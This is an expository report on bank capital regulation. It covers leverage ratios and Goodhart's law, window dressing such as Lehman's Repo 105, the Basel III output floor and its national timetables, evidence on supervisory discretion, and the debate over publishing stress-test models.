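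In *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, a newspaper column about the speech, the economist John Kay offered an explanation based on Goodhart's law. He argued that the risk-weighted ratio was a regulatory target and the leverage ratio was not. Banks had spent years improving their risk-weighted ratios, so those ratios no longer revealed much about their condition. If this is right, the leverage ratio predicted failures well partly because few of the large international banks were managing their balance sheets to meet it, and it should become less informative once regulators make it binding.

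American banks provide a rough test because they were already subject to a leverage ratio. Haldane and Madouros examined about 8,500 insured American banks, 442 of which went into receivership after 2007. The ranking was reversed in this sample, with the risk-based ratio clearly predicting failure and the leverage ratio not statistically significant at the usual levels. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge that the leverage rule may have encouraged these banks to choose riskier assets, which only the risk-based ratio would reflect.

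Their other explanation is that most of these banks were small and had simple loans, which risk weights can measure reasonably well. To choose between the two, they compared a five-indicator model of bank failure with single-indicator models. Given data on only 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than assuming every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a model that used only a measure of liquidity. Haldane and Madouros infer that simple rules can do better even for simple banks, which would favor the Goodhart explanation. But comparing failure models with different numbers of indicators doesn't directly test whether to weight assets by risk.

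Yang's *Predicting bank failures* examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio for larger banks, while both mattered for smaller ones. These banks were also American, and so already subject to a leverage rule, which doesn't seem to have destroyed the ratio's value as a warning. Risk weights were probably least reliable for large, complicated banks, and the large international banks' leverage ratios were probably a better warning in the crisis than they would have been if those banks had been trying to raise them.

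### The ratio as a target

The United States tried flat ratios before it adopted risk weights. In 1981 regulators set minimum ratios of capital to total assets for most banks, and by 1985 the minimum was 5.5% for what they called primary capital. The calculation omitted promises not on the balance sheet. Banks issued many more standby letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if its customer doesn't. These earned a fee and exposed the bank to much the same loss as a loan, but required no capital. There was also concern that the ratios encouraged banks to hold fewer safe, low-yielding assets. Both problems helped persuade regulators to adopt the 1988 Accord.

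It is harder to say how much of the growth in letters of credit the ratios caused, because large companies were also increasingly borrowing from investors instead of banks, and they needed bank guarantees to do so.

A firm can also raise its leverage ratio by shrinking its balance sheet just before its reporting date. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, did this with a transaction it called Repo 105. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm sells bonds for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the bonds stay on the firm's balance sheet. Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash, and argued that this larger margin allowed it to record the transaction as a sale.

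Suppose a firm has $100 of assets and $4 of capital, a ratio of 4%. Just before the quarter ends, it records the sale of $10 of bonds and uses the cash to pay off other debts. It now reports $4 of capital on $90 of assets, or 4.4%. A few days later it borrows the money again and buys the bonds back, as the original deal required.

According to Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, the firm removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in this way at the end of May 2008. It reported net assets of 12.1 times its equity, but without Repo 105 the figure would have been 13.9. These transactions cost more than ordinary repos, and Lehman didn't disclose them to investors. It couldn't get an American law firm to confirm that they were true sales, so it relied on an opinion under English law and ran the trades through London.

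Lehman used Repo 105 to reassure investors and rating agencies, who were watching its leverage closely. Lehman was not subject to a bank's leverage ratio, so the case shows how a firm can manipulate a leverage figure under pressure, but not how banks respond to a legal minimum. Repo 105 was also closer to fraud than most of the arbitrage described so far, because the accounts misled even careful readers.

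Banks can get a similar result without any dispute over accounting by lending less for a few days. Benjamin Munyan of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research found in 2015 that before each quarter ended, non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of the American repo market, about a tenth of that market. Many of these banks reported their leverage as of the last day of the quarter, while American banks had to use averages.

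Averaging exposure over the quarter removes most of the benefit of shrinking just for the reporting date. If a bank shrinks by $10 for three days of a 90-day quarter, its average exposure falls by only 33 cents. Regulators can also keep the reporting dates secret. Haldane and Madouros mention that from 1869, American national banks had to report their condition on dates they did not know in advance, to prevent window dressing. American banks' quarterly filings are still named "call reports", although banks now know the dates in advance.

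### More risk against more capital

Window dressing affects what a bank reports. The more basic objection to a leverage ratio is that it leads banks to choose riskier assets, as in the swap above, which might cancel the benefit of the extra capital.

Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, examined this trade-off with a model and with data on European banks. In the model, a bank bound by the leverage ratio takes more risk, but two things restrain it. If it takes too much, the risk weights start to bind again. Its shareholders also have more to lose, which makes them somewhat more careful. The bank ends up less likely to fail. This result depends on a rare shock that hits safe and risky assets alike and that the risk weights don't fully cover. If such shocks don't matter, there is little reason to accept the conclusion, but the crisis of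 2007–2009 makes them plausible.

Acosta Smith and colleagues used data from 2005 to 2014 to compare banks with leverage ratios below 3% to banks above that level, before and after the Basel Committee announced its plans at the end of 2009. The announcement gave only the banks below 3% a reason to change. Their risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, rose 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have.

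To judge whether this mattered, the researchers estimated how leverage and risk each affected a bank's chance of distress. For highly leveraged banks, the benefit of a higher leverage ratio was about ten times the harm from more risk. They also simulated minimum ratios of 3%, 4% and 5%. In every case the estimated chance of distress fell, even when they assumed that banks would take three times the additional risk estimated from the data.

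To see roughly why, take a bank with $100 of assets, $30 of risk-weighted assets and $2 of capital. A 3% minimum leverage ratio requires it to raise its capital to $3, an increase of 50%. If its risk-weighted assets rise to $32.50, its measured risk increases by about 8%.

The estimate's main weakness is its measure of risk, which could make it too low or too high. Risk-weighted assets do not rise when a bank moves to higher-yielding securities with the same risk weight, and Efing's German evidence suggests that some banks would make this move first. Measured risk could also rise without any change in the assets, because once a leverage ratio binds, a low probability of default (PD) no longer reduces required capital and banks have less reason to report one.

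American evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2014 regulators finalized a stricter leverage ratio for the largest American banks, to take full effect in 2018. Morgan, Choi and Holcomb found that the affected banks moved into riskier securities almost as soon as the rule was final. The banks seem to have bought riskier securities, not merely sold safe ones. Overall bank risk did not increase, evidently because the banks with the lowest leverage ratios also raised the most capital.

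The shift did not show up in lending. *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (2020), a post about this research on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, suggests that buying securities is a cheaper and more predictable way to add risk than finding new borrowers. A regulator who watched only banks' loans, or who started watching in 2018, would have missed the shift.

The objection is correct about how banks respond, but the available estimates suggest the response is small compared with the capital the rule adds. Those estimates are for a leverage ratio used alongside risk weights. If the leverage ratio were the only rule, the bank in the earlier swap could have replaced all $60 of its government bonds without needing more capital.

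### The American rule after 2025

American law sets several leverage ratios. Every bank under the general capital rule must have Tier 1 capital of at least 4% of its average assets. Large banks must also meet the supplementary leverage ratio, a 3% minimum that counts off-balance-sheet exposures. The eight or so largest groups face a further requirement on top of the 3%. *Regulatory Capital Rule* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2025) recently reduced this extra requirement. The change took effect on April 1, 2026, though banks could adopt it from January.

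| | Old requirement | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Holding company | 5% | 3% plus half the group's surcharge |
| Subsidiary bank | 6% | 3% plus half the group's surcharge, up to 4% |

The surcharge is the extra risk-based capital that the most important banks must hold, calculated by the international method. For a group with a surcharge of 2.5%, the holding company's requirement is now 4.25%. A holding company that falls short faces limits on dividends and some bonuses.

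FDIC staff estimated that the change would reduce required Tier 1 capital at the holding companies by $13 billion in total (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Risk-based rules often require these companies to hold more capital anyway. The reduction at subsidiary banks is far larger, at more than $200 billion, although the holding companies' own requirements limit how much of this capital can leave the group.

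The regulators want the leverage ratio to be a backstop that seldom binds, because a ratio that binds regularly encourages swaps like the earlier one from bonds into business loans. They were particularly worried about the market for US government bonds, in which the largest banks are dealers. In March 2020, investors rushed to sell these bonds and dealers were reluctant to take more of them. The Federal Reserve responded by excluding government bonds and banks' deposits with it from the ratio until March 2021.

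That episode also showed that a leverage ratio can tighten in a sudden panic, just when others need large banks to buy. Savers move money into those banks, and the ratio tightens as the banks' safe assets grow. This complicates a common argument for leverage ratios, that they are tight in a boom, when measured risk is low, and loose in a bust. *Leverage and Risk-Weighted Capital Requirements*, a study in the International Journal of Central Banking, uses a model with that pattern.

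Many commenters opposed the proposal. Some saw too little evidence that the ratio was constraining dealers, and one pointed out that insured banks and the main dealers had more than doubled their exposure to US government bonds, relative to other assets, over the previous decade. Others expected banks to pay out the released capital or lend it to hedge funds. One suggested raising the risk-based requirements instead, which would also stop the leverage ratio from binding, but by adding capital.

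Critics also objected that risk weights don't properly capture the danger of government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. This is a fair criticism of a zero weight but a weaker argument for the old leverage ratio, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 shows. The bank had lost heavily on government-backed bonds but reported a leverage ratio of about 8%, because the rules let it leave most of those losses out of its capital.

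The regulators' case is strongest if the risk weights are roughly right, because a binding leverage ratio then distorts good incentives. If banks are understating their risk, a leverage ratio that rarely binds offers little protection until the understatement is large. For a group that must hold Tier 1 capital of 12% of its risk-weighted assets, the old 5% ratio started to bind when its average risk weight fell below about 42%. At 4.25%, the ratio starts to bind at about 35%, so the group can report a lower average risk weight before the ratio stops it from lowering its capital requirement further.

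American regulators give the leverage ratio a much more prominent role for small banks. A qualifying community bank can choose to meet a single, higher leverage ratio and ignore risk weights. RegAlert's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026) reports that this ratio fell from 9% to 8% on July 1, 2026, making about 477 more banks eligible. The United States thus relies on leverage alone for some of its smallest banks and uses it as a backstop for the largest, even though the crisis evidence for it was strongest for the largest banks and weakest for the smallest. The arrangement is easier to defend as a way to reduce compliance costs, because it saves a small bank a good deal of paperwork while the 8% minimum still requires far more capital than the largest banks must hold against the same assets.

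## Floors under the results of internal models

The final part of Basel III lets banks keep their own estimates of risk but limits how much capital those estimates can save them. It sets minimum values for some of the formula's inputs, disallows models where nobody can check them, and puts a floor under the total.

### Minimum inputs

Under Basel II, a bank could not use a probability of default below 0.03% for a company, however sound the company was. Basel III raised this minimum to 0.05%. For a $100 loan with a 2.5-year maturity and a loss given default (LGD) of 45%, the change raises the smallest possible capital requirement from $1.16 to $1.57. A bank that estimates its own LGD could still lower the requirement by using a lower estimate, so Basel III also sets a minimum LGD of 25% for unsecured business loans. With both minimums, the requirement for a $100 unsecured loan of the same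 maturity can't go below 87 cents.

These minimums catch only extreme estimates. The bank that reported a PD of 0.5% instead of 1% saved $1.82, and neither minimum would have prevented this. In the German data, the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs defaulted about nine times as often as reported, so raising a PD of 0.03% to 0.05% would have corrected little of the error. Regulators could set the minimum much higher, but then most sound companies would get the same PD even if their risks differed.

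### Operational risk

Some risks are so hard to model that setting minimum values for a model's inputs doesn't help. One is operational risk, the risk of loss from fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and similar mishaps. Basel II let banks use their own models to estimate a yearly operational loss so large that only one year in a thousand would be worse. A bank could do this with as little as five years of its own loss records.

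The credit formula also assumes a one-in-a-thousand year, but the regulator extrapolates from ordinary years to terrible ones, and the bank supplies only estimates that can eventually be compared with defaults. For operational risk, the bank's own model did the extrapolating. Two analysts could fit different curves to the same five years of records, get very different answers, and never find out who was right.

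Basel III therefore replaced these models with a formula based mainly on a bank's income and expenses. A bank with €2 billion on this measure must hold capital equal to 12% of the first billion and 15% of the second, or €270 million. The formula can adjust this amount for the bank's past losses, but countries may turn the adjustment off, and the EU has done so. As a result, an EU bank that has just paid a large fine needs no more capital for operational risk than a careful bank of the same size.

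A bank can't negotiate a lower result from this formula, but the formula may not measure the risk very well. Travis Hill, chair of the FDIC, the American deposit insurer, doubts that a complex standard formula can measure operational risk accurately and has asked about a simpler one, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

Withdrawing a model doesn't always raise the capital requirement. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the latest American proposals, reproduces the regulators' estimates for the nine largest bank groups. Risk-weighted assets for operational risk total $1,745 billion under the banks' models and would total $927 billion under the proposed formula. The models' total was probably high because it reflected the huge legal settlements that followed the financial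 crisis.

Basel III also restricted models where defaults are rare. Banks may no longer use their own estimates of LGD for loans to other banks and large companies. Firestone and Rezende had found that American banks disagreed most widely on LGD.

### The output floor

The output floor applies to a bank's total, after the models have produced their results:

risk-weighted assets that count = max(modelled figure, 72.5% × standard figure)

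The standard figure is what the bank would get if it used the regulator's weights for everything. For a bank with a standard figure of $100, it works like this:

| Modelled figure | Figure that counts | Capital required at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | $90 | $7.20 |
| $72.50 | $72.50 | $5.80 |
| $50 | $72.50 | $5.80 |
| $40 | $72.50 | $5.80 |

A bank whose models produce a requirement of $50, already below the floor, gains no capital relief by lowering that figure to $40. A supervisor doesn't have to prove that the $50 is wrong, which could take a decade. But the bank can still go up to 27.5% below the standardised requirement before it reaches the floor, and within that range understating risk reduces its capital requirement as much as it did without the floor.

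The floor also lets a high figure for one portfolio offset a low figure for another. Suppose a bank has two portfolios, each with a standard figure of $100. If its models give $100 for the first, the floor has no effect unless they give less than $45 for the second.

Once the floor binds, the bank's incentive shifts to reducing the figure calculated with the standard weights. Each $10 cut from that figure saves 58 cents of capital. The bank can make such cuts through a synthetic risk transfer, in which investors agree to take the first losses on a pool of loans. It can also get a higher valuation for a house, because Basel III's standard mortgage weights depend on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

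The floor also brings back the old problem of banks choosing riskier loans within a category. When the floor sets a bank's requirement, every additional $100 business loan with a 100% standard weight requires $5.80 of capital, whether the model's requirement would be $1.57 or $11.99. A bank with $100 of such loans and modelled risk-weighted assets of $50 could replace about $17 of its safest loans with loans to struggling restaurant chains before it needed any more capital. Beyond that, the modelled figure would exceed the floor of $72.50 and determine the requirement. Keeping the model alongside the floor therefore limits this substitution, provided that the model rates the restaurant loans as risky.

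### From temporary floors to the 2017 agreement

Regulators had worried from the start that internal models would reduce capital too far. When Basel II took effect, the capital requirement for a bank moving to internal models could not fall below 95% of the Basel I amount in the first year, 90% in the second and 80% in the third. The Committee meant this floor to be temporary but kept it after the financial crisis. EU law kept an 80% floor until the end of 2017. Countries applied the floor differently, and it depended on the 1988 Basel I calculation, which banks otherwise no longer needed.

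The United States made its floor permanent through section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, known as the Collins Amendment. The amendment makes the capital requirements that apply to banks generally a minimum for the largest banks as well. Those banks must calculate their capital ratios with both the standard weights and their own models, and the lower ratio counts, which amounts to an output floor of 100%.

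In the estimates that Debevoise reproduces, the nine largest groups had standard risk-weighted assets of $7,673 billion and a modelled total of $7,362 billion. As a group, they gained nothing from their models, although individual banks may have. A floor of 72.5% of the standard figure would have been $5,563 billion, far below the modelled total, so it would have had no effect. The two totals aren't quite comparable, because only the modelled one includes operational risk. For credit risk alone, the modelled figure was about a third lower than the standard one.

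The rest of the world got a lower floor. The Basel Committee suggested a range of 60% to 90% in 2016 and settled on 72.5% a year later, as a compromise between American and European negotiators. The Committee estimated that the whole 2017 package would barely change the average capital requirement for large international banks, because increases at some would offset decreases at others.

European banks had relied more on models and had more to lose. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, estimated in 2019 that the full package would raise their minimum requirements by about 24% and leave them €135 billion short of capital. This estimate was probably too high because it assumed that banks would not change what they held. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that the fully phased-in rules would increase risk-weighted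 assets by 8%, or €500 billion, by 2033. At the minimum capital ratio of 8%, that increase would require €40 billion of capital.

There is little direct evidence on how banks behave when this kind of floor binds, because most countries have only begun to phase it in. The best guide is probably evidence from the leverage ratio, where banks' shift to riskier assets was small compared with the capital the rule added.

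### Safe mortgages

Banks object that a floor penalizes portfolios that really are safe, and their usual example is home mortgages in countries where few people default. Suppose a bank lends half the value of a house and estimates a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 10%. Basel's formula for mortgages then gives a risk weight of 7.8%. The standard weight is 20%, and 72.5% of that is 14.5%.

| $100 mortgage | Capital required |
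|---|---|
| Bank's model | $0.62 |
| Output floor, if it binds | $1.16 |
| Leverage ratio of 3%, if it binds | $3.00 |

If the estimates are right, the floor nearly doubles the requirement for no good reason. The bank might respond by selling its safest mortgages and keeping the riskier ones, as American banks did with their business loans in the 1990s.

The main reply is that low past losses don't show that the estimates are right. A bank's records may cover thirty years of rising house prices, or a period in which the government supported people who lost their jobs. All the banks in a country will have similar records, so their estimates can share an error, and the floor insures against it. This insurance is cheap in the example, because 54 cents of extra capital costs the bank about 4 cents a year at the 8 cents per dollar used earlier. And for a bank that held only such mortgages, the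 leverage ratio would become the binding limit long before the floor did.

That reply is good but incomplete, because some of these portfolios surely are as safe as the models imply, and the floor doesn't distinguish them from the riskier ones. Another objection is that the floor is no longer necessary because the models have improved. A senior official at the French bank regulator has argued that the European Central Bank's review, and the repairs that followed, already dealt with unjustified differences between banks, according to a summary published with *Banks slam zombie floors in Basel endgame proposal*. But banks will keep revising their models, and they will still have the same reasons to prefer lower numbers.

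### Where the rules stand

| | Start of the floor | Full 72.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Original Basel timetable | 2022, at 50% | 2027 |
| Australia | 2023, at 72.5% | 2023 |
| Canada | 2023, at 65% | Postponed indefinitely in 2025, at 67.5% |
| European Union | 2025, at 50% | 2030, with reliefs until the end of 2032 |
| United Kingdom | 2027, at 60% | 2030 |
| United States | None | None |

The Basel Committee delayed its timetable by a year during the pandemic. Britain postponed its start more than once, and in January 2025 its regulator set a new start date of January 1, 2027. The EU's floor is 55% in 2026.

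The EU's reliefs keep the 72.5% but lower the standard weights it multiplies. If mortgage losses have been very low, a member state may let its banks use a weight of 10% instead of 20% for the safest part of a mortgage. The floor for the mortgage above then drops to 58 cents, slightly less than the bank's own model requires.

The relief for business loans makes the floor depend on banks' own PDs, even though regulators introduced the floor because they did not fully trust those PDs. Most European companies have no credit rating, so their standard weight is 100%. Until the end of 2032, a bank may use 65% in the floor calculation if its own PD for the company is no higher than 0.5%. For a bank at the floor, using the lower weight reduces the capital requirement on a $100 loan from $5.80 to $3.77.

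Banks would like these reliefs to last. In *Rewriting the output floor* (2026), Walker found that making them permanent would cut European requirements more by 2033 than the other options for reform. Wilkes reported in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (2026) that the French regulator favors permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting. The Dutch supervisor is resisting even though the floor hurts its own banks, which hold many low-loss mortgages. In June, European regulators rejected the industry's calls for major changes, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Sector Unhappy With EU Updates to Capital Regulations* (2026). The EBA aims to advise on future revisions before the end of the year.

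In March 2026, US regulators instead proposed to abolish internal models for credit and operational risk at the largest banks and to replace the two calculations with one. Federal Reserve staff Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, judged that the new standard approach would be simpler and more robust than the models. Banks could still use models for market risk, which would make up about 7% of the largest groups' risk-weighted assets. The proposal has no output floor. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe’s next chore*, reported that this left the EU with difficult decisions about its own floor.

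Abolishing the models would still leave banks' judgment in the calculation. A loan to a company would get a 65% weight, instead of today's 100%, if the bank's internal rating system classed the company as investment grade. That would reduce the capital for a $100 loan from $8 to $5.20. The bank would have to use the ratings in its own business, check them every year and compare them with outside information. German banks had to meet similar conditions, but they still underestimated the probability that borrowers would default.

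The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposals six to one. Michelle Bowman expects the final vote by the end of the year, according to Reuters (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). The regulators had not proposed an effective date for the rules.

The expected increase in capital requirements shrank with each draft. In 2023 the regulators estimated that their plan would raise core capital requirements by 16% at the affected bank groups, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9% at the most important ones, EconoTimes reports. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the 2026 Basel proposal would raise requirements by 1.4% on its own, but lower them by 4.8% when combined with related changes to stress tests and to the surcharge for the most important banks. Five trade groups still asked for further reductions in June, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Groups Push to Reduce Basel Proposal Capital Charges*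 (2026).

A long phase-in is reasonable because a bank that must raise capital quickly may stop lending instead. But it also gives opponents years to argue against a rule that isn't yet binding, and each country that delays lets banks elsewhere complain of unfair competition. In 2025 the EU postponed its new market-risk rules for a second time, citing delays abroad. Australia avoided this risk by applying the full floor on the first day. The Collins Amendment has also lasted since 2010, probably partly because only Congress can repeal it. European law still sets the floor at 72.5%, but lobbying has already changed what it is a percentage of, which is much harder for the public to notice than a lower percentage would be.

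## Supervisory discretion and stress tests

Banks can work around a written rule because it is fixed. Supervisory discretion is a supervisor's power to require more than the written rule does, based on judgment. A supervisor may add to a bank's capital requirement, refuse to approve its internal model, or treat a transaction according to its substance instead of its legal form.

Suppose the supervisor of the small bank at the start of this report notices that nearly all the bank's mortgages are in one town with a single large employer. No risk weight reflects this. If the supervisor adds two percentage points to the 8% minimum, the bank's requirement rises from $4.80 to $6, which is all the capital it has. A supervisor could also require capital for a one-year credit line that a bank has renewed five times as if it were a longer one, much as Spain's regulator refused to accept that liquidity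 guarantees carried little risk.

### The case for judgment, and Ward's doubts

The economist Arturo Estrella argued in the 1990s that banking is too complicated to specify fully in advance and changes too quickly for a fixed formula to keep up. Supervisors who use judgment can respond to schemes that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, and to risks that are hard to quantify, such as incompetent management.

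Jonathan Ward, a former bank supervisor at the Bank of England, accepted much of this. In the working paper *The Supervisory Approach* (Ward, 2002), he valued a short conversation with a bank's senior managers more than a day spent on its figures. But Basel II was about to rely much more heavily on supervisors, and Ward thought there was almost no evidence on whether supervision worked. Supervisors might lack the information, skill, power or incentive to do it well.

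Bankers always know more about their own bank, and they can raise many counterarguments that take a supervisor days to answer. A supervisor's threats may not be believable either. As a junior supervisor, Ward thought the Bank of England's only real weapon was taking away a bank's licence, and large banks knew it would never do that to them. The same problem arose when the Federal Reserve told big trading banks to have value-at-risk models ready by January 1998. The banks had no system for calculating the standard requirement instead, so refusing to approve a model would have caused serious trouble for both the bank and the Federal Reserve.

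Ward found supervisors' incentives the hardest to fix. Banks complain only when they think their supervisor is too harsh. A bank failure brings a public inquiry, but nobody sees the failures that a supervisor prevents. Once a bank is in trouble, its supervisor may prefer to overlook the losses and hope they shrink, which is known as forbearance. But Ward thought embarrassment was an underrated tool, because an executive whose bank gets a worse rating has to explain it to the board.

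Ward proposed keeping both supervision and simple numerical rules, accepting that banks would find some gaps, and getting better at enforcing and revising the rules. For developing countries, where skilled supervisors are scarce and corruption is a greater danger, Ward's *The New Basel Accord and Developing Countries* (2002) recommended as little discretion as possible, with several simple limits that back each other up.

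### Evidence that supervision changes behavior

Researchers have since found ways to measure the effects of supervision, which Ward said nobody knew. Supervisors pay most attention to banks that are already risky, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others could make supervision look harmful.

John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche avoided this problem in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) by studying an office move. In 1983 the regional supervisor of savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders funded by deposits) for Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went along, and the number of examinations fell by about a third. The lenders hadn't caused this sudden drop in supervision. Compared with similar lenders elsewhere, they grew faster and took more risk, especially in real estate,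 and their failures were more costly. Texas was also going through an oil and property boom, which Kandrac and Schlusche tried to separate from the effect of the move. The study covers only one district, and the effect of a drastic loss of staff is weak evidence for what would happen if a working office added a few more examiners.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, examines more ordinary differences in how much attention supervisors give banks. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts, and records of supervisors' hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after adjusting for size and complexity. A bank can be among the five largest in a district of small banks, while a bank of the same size in New York ranks far lower. Hirtle and colleagues matched such pairs and found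 that the banks with more attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is encouraging, though a locally prominent bank may differ from its match in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

The effect also depends on who is supervising. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks, on a schedule fixed by law. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the ratings that the two gave the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal examination. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that supervisors were lenient because they hoped to get a job at a bank. State supervisors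 seemed to worry more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

Ward therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about whether supervision can work, but right that its results depend on the supervisor's incentives. Banks did not become safer between a federal examination and the state examination that followed.

### How stress tests work

A stress test estimates a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical crisis. Regulators write the scenario, then use models to estimate how much each bank would lose on its loans as house prices fall and unemployment rises. The test depends on judgment as well as calculation, because regulators have to decide which risks to include in the scenario.

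American regulators ran their first big stress test in early 2009, when investors no longer believed banks' own accounts. Michael Barr, who was then at the Treasury and later headed supervision at the Federal Reserve, describes it in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Ten of the 19 institutions tested had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of those ten found private investors within six months. Publishing each bank's results helped restore confidence, but so did the government's promise to supply capital if investors would not.

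From 2011 the Federal Reserve reviewed large banks' capital plans every year. It ran its own models on detailed data from the banks, and it separately judged how well each bank understood its risks. It could block a bank's dividends on either ground. Banks complained that the second part was subjective and that the whole exercise was unpredictable. In 2020 the Federal Reserve dropped the power to object on grounds of judgment and turned the test result into a capital requirement, the stress capital buffer:

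buffer = max(projected fall in the capital ratio + one year of dividends, 2.5%)

The capital here is common equity, and the buffer comes on top of a 4.5% minimum. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) reports that the projected fall shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026. For a bank that matched those figures and paid dividends worth 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets, the formula would give:

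| | 2024 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Projected fall plus dividends | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Stress capital buffer | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Common equity required per $100 of risk-weighted assets | $7.90 | $7.00 |

The most important banks must add their surcharge. The stress test had started as a supervisory tool but was becoming another rule. Barr thinks in retrospect that the 2020 change may have reduced the test's value, because it left the Federal Reserve less able to account for what was unusual about a particular bank.

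### Should banks know the test in advance?

A bank that knows exactly how the regulator's model works can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates, but a bank that doesn't know may avoid useful lending for fear of failing the stress test. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) presents a small model of the regulator's choice whether to reveal its model, with a simple numerical example.

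A safe asset always pays $1. A risky one pays $2 in normal times and somewhere between nothing and $1 in a crisis. Suppose a crisis has a 20% chance of happening, and that if the bank holds the risky asset when it comes, the damage to everyone else is $3.50. On average, compared with the safe asset:

bank's gain = $0.60 + 0.2 × crisis value

society's gain = bank's gain − $0.70

The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society is better off with it only if the asset's value in a crisis is above 50 cents. The bank knows this value, but the regulator has only a model's estimate, which may be too high or too low. The bank passes the test if the estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and also bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

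When the regulator publishes the estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even if it knows the asset would be worth 10 cents in a crisis. When the estimate is secret, the bank has to weigh the chance of failing. Suppose an asset with a crisis value of 50 cents gains the bank 70 cents if it passes and costs it $1 if it fails. The bank will buy the asset only if the chance of passing is at least 1/1.7, or about 59%. If the pass mark is 50 cents and the model overestimates as often as it underestimates, the asset has only a 50% chance of passing. The bank therefore avoids it, along with some slightly better assets that society would want the bank to buy.

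The regulator can correct this by lowering the pass mark until the borderline asset has a 59% chance. The bank then chooses the risky asset exactly when society would. Leitner and Williams show that full secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can adjust the pass mark this way.

Secrecy works less well if banks don't much mind failing. If failure costs only 10 cents, the bank will gamble on the borderline asset whenever its chance of passing is above 12.5%. To deter the bank, the regulator would have to fail that asset seven times out of eight, and would fail many good assets too. The regulator can then do better by revealing a little, such as whether the estimate is above or below some cutoff. Bad news discourages the bank from gambling, though good news encourages it to take too much risk.

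Publishing the stress-test model can also be better than hiding it when banks differ a lot but all face the same pass mark, because no single mark suits both cautious and bold banks. Like Blum's argument for the leverage ratio, this analysis assumes that the bank knows its own risk.

A stress test model that regulators use every year may become predictable even if they keep it secret. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in a 2015 paper, *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, that projected losses for banks tested in both 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated between the two years. Losses under different scenarios in the 2014 test were also closely correlated. This doesn't show that banks were gaming the test, since large banks' loans change slowly and a consistent test should give similar results for similar loans. But a bank could predict its result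 fairly well without seeing the model, and Glasserman and Tangirala suggested more varied scenarios.

Banks could predict that the test would involve a deep recession, and they exploited this. In the late 2010s, Barr reports, some bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in such a recession. Suppose a bank pays $5 million for a three-month contract that pays $1 billion if share prices halve. The contract is cheap because hardly anyone expects this to happen, but in the test it reduces the bank's losses by $1 billion. In a real downturn, the contract might expire before the worst came, and a new one would cost far more. These hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Regulators had not anticipated them in any rule, and supervisors eventually dealt with them through ordinary supervision, which is the kind of response that supporters of discretion expect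 from it.

### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

Once the test set a capital requirement, banks could argue that they had a right to comment on it, as with any other rule. Their trade groups sued in December 2024. The Federal Reserve, expecting the lawsuit, had already promised to publish its models, and in October 2025 it proposed to do so and to take public comments on the scenarios each year.

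Bowman (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that the stress test had always lacked transparency and a meaningful way to appeal, and that its results varied too much from year to year. Publishing the models would let banks plan and let outsiders find mistakes. The second benefit is important because a secret model can be wrong for years without anyone outside noticing. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, points out that little is known about how accurate these models are, because regulators keep the details confidential.

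Barr voted against the proposal, having already compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". Barr's dissent, a statement with the same title (2025), predicts that banks will buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate, and that many banks will buy the same ones. It also warns that each round of comments will tend to lower requirements, because banks will object to whatever makes the models too harsh and stay quiet about whatever makes them too lenient. Changing a model will also take longer. The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, had this problem before 2008. Their regulator wrote the model into a published rule and left it essentially unchanged while the mortgage market deteriorated.

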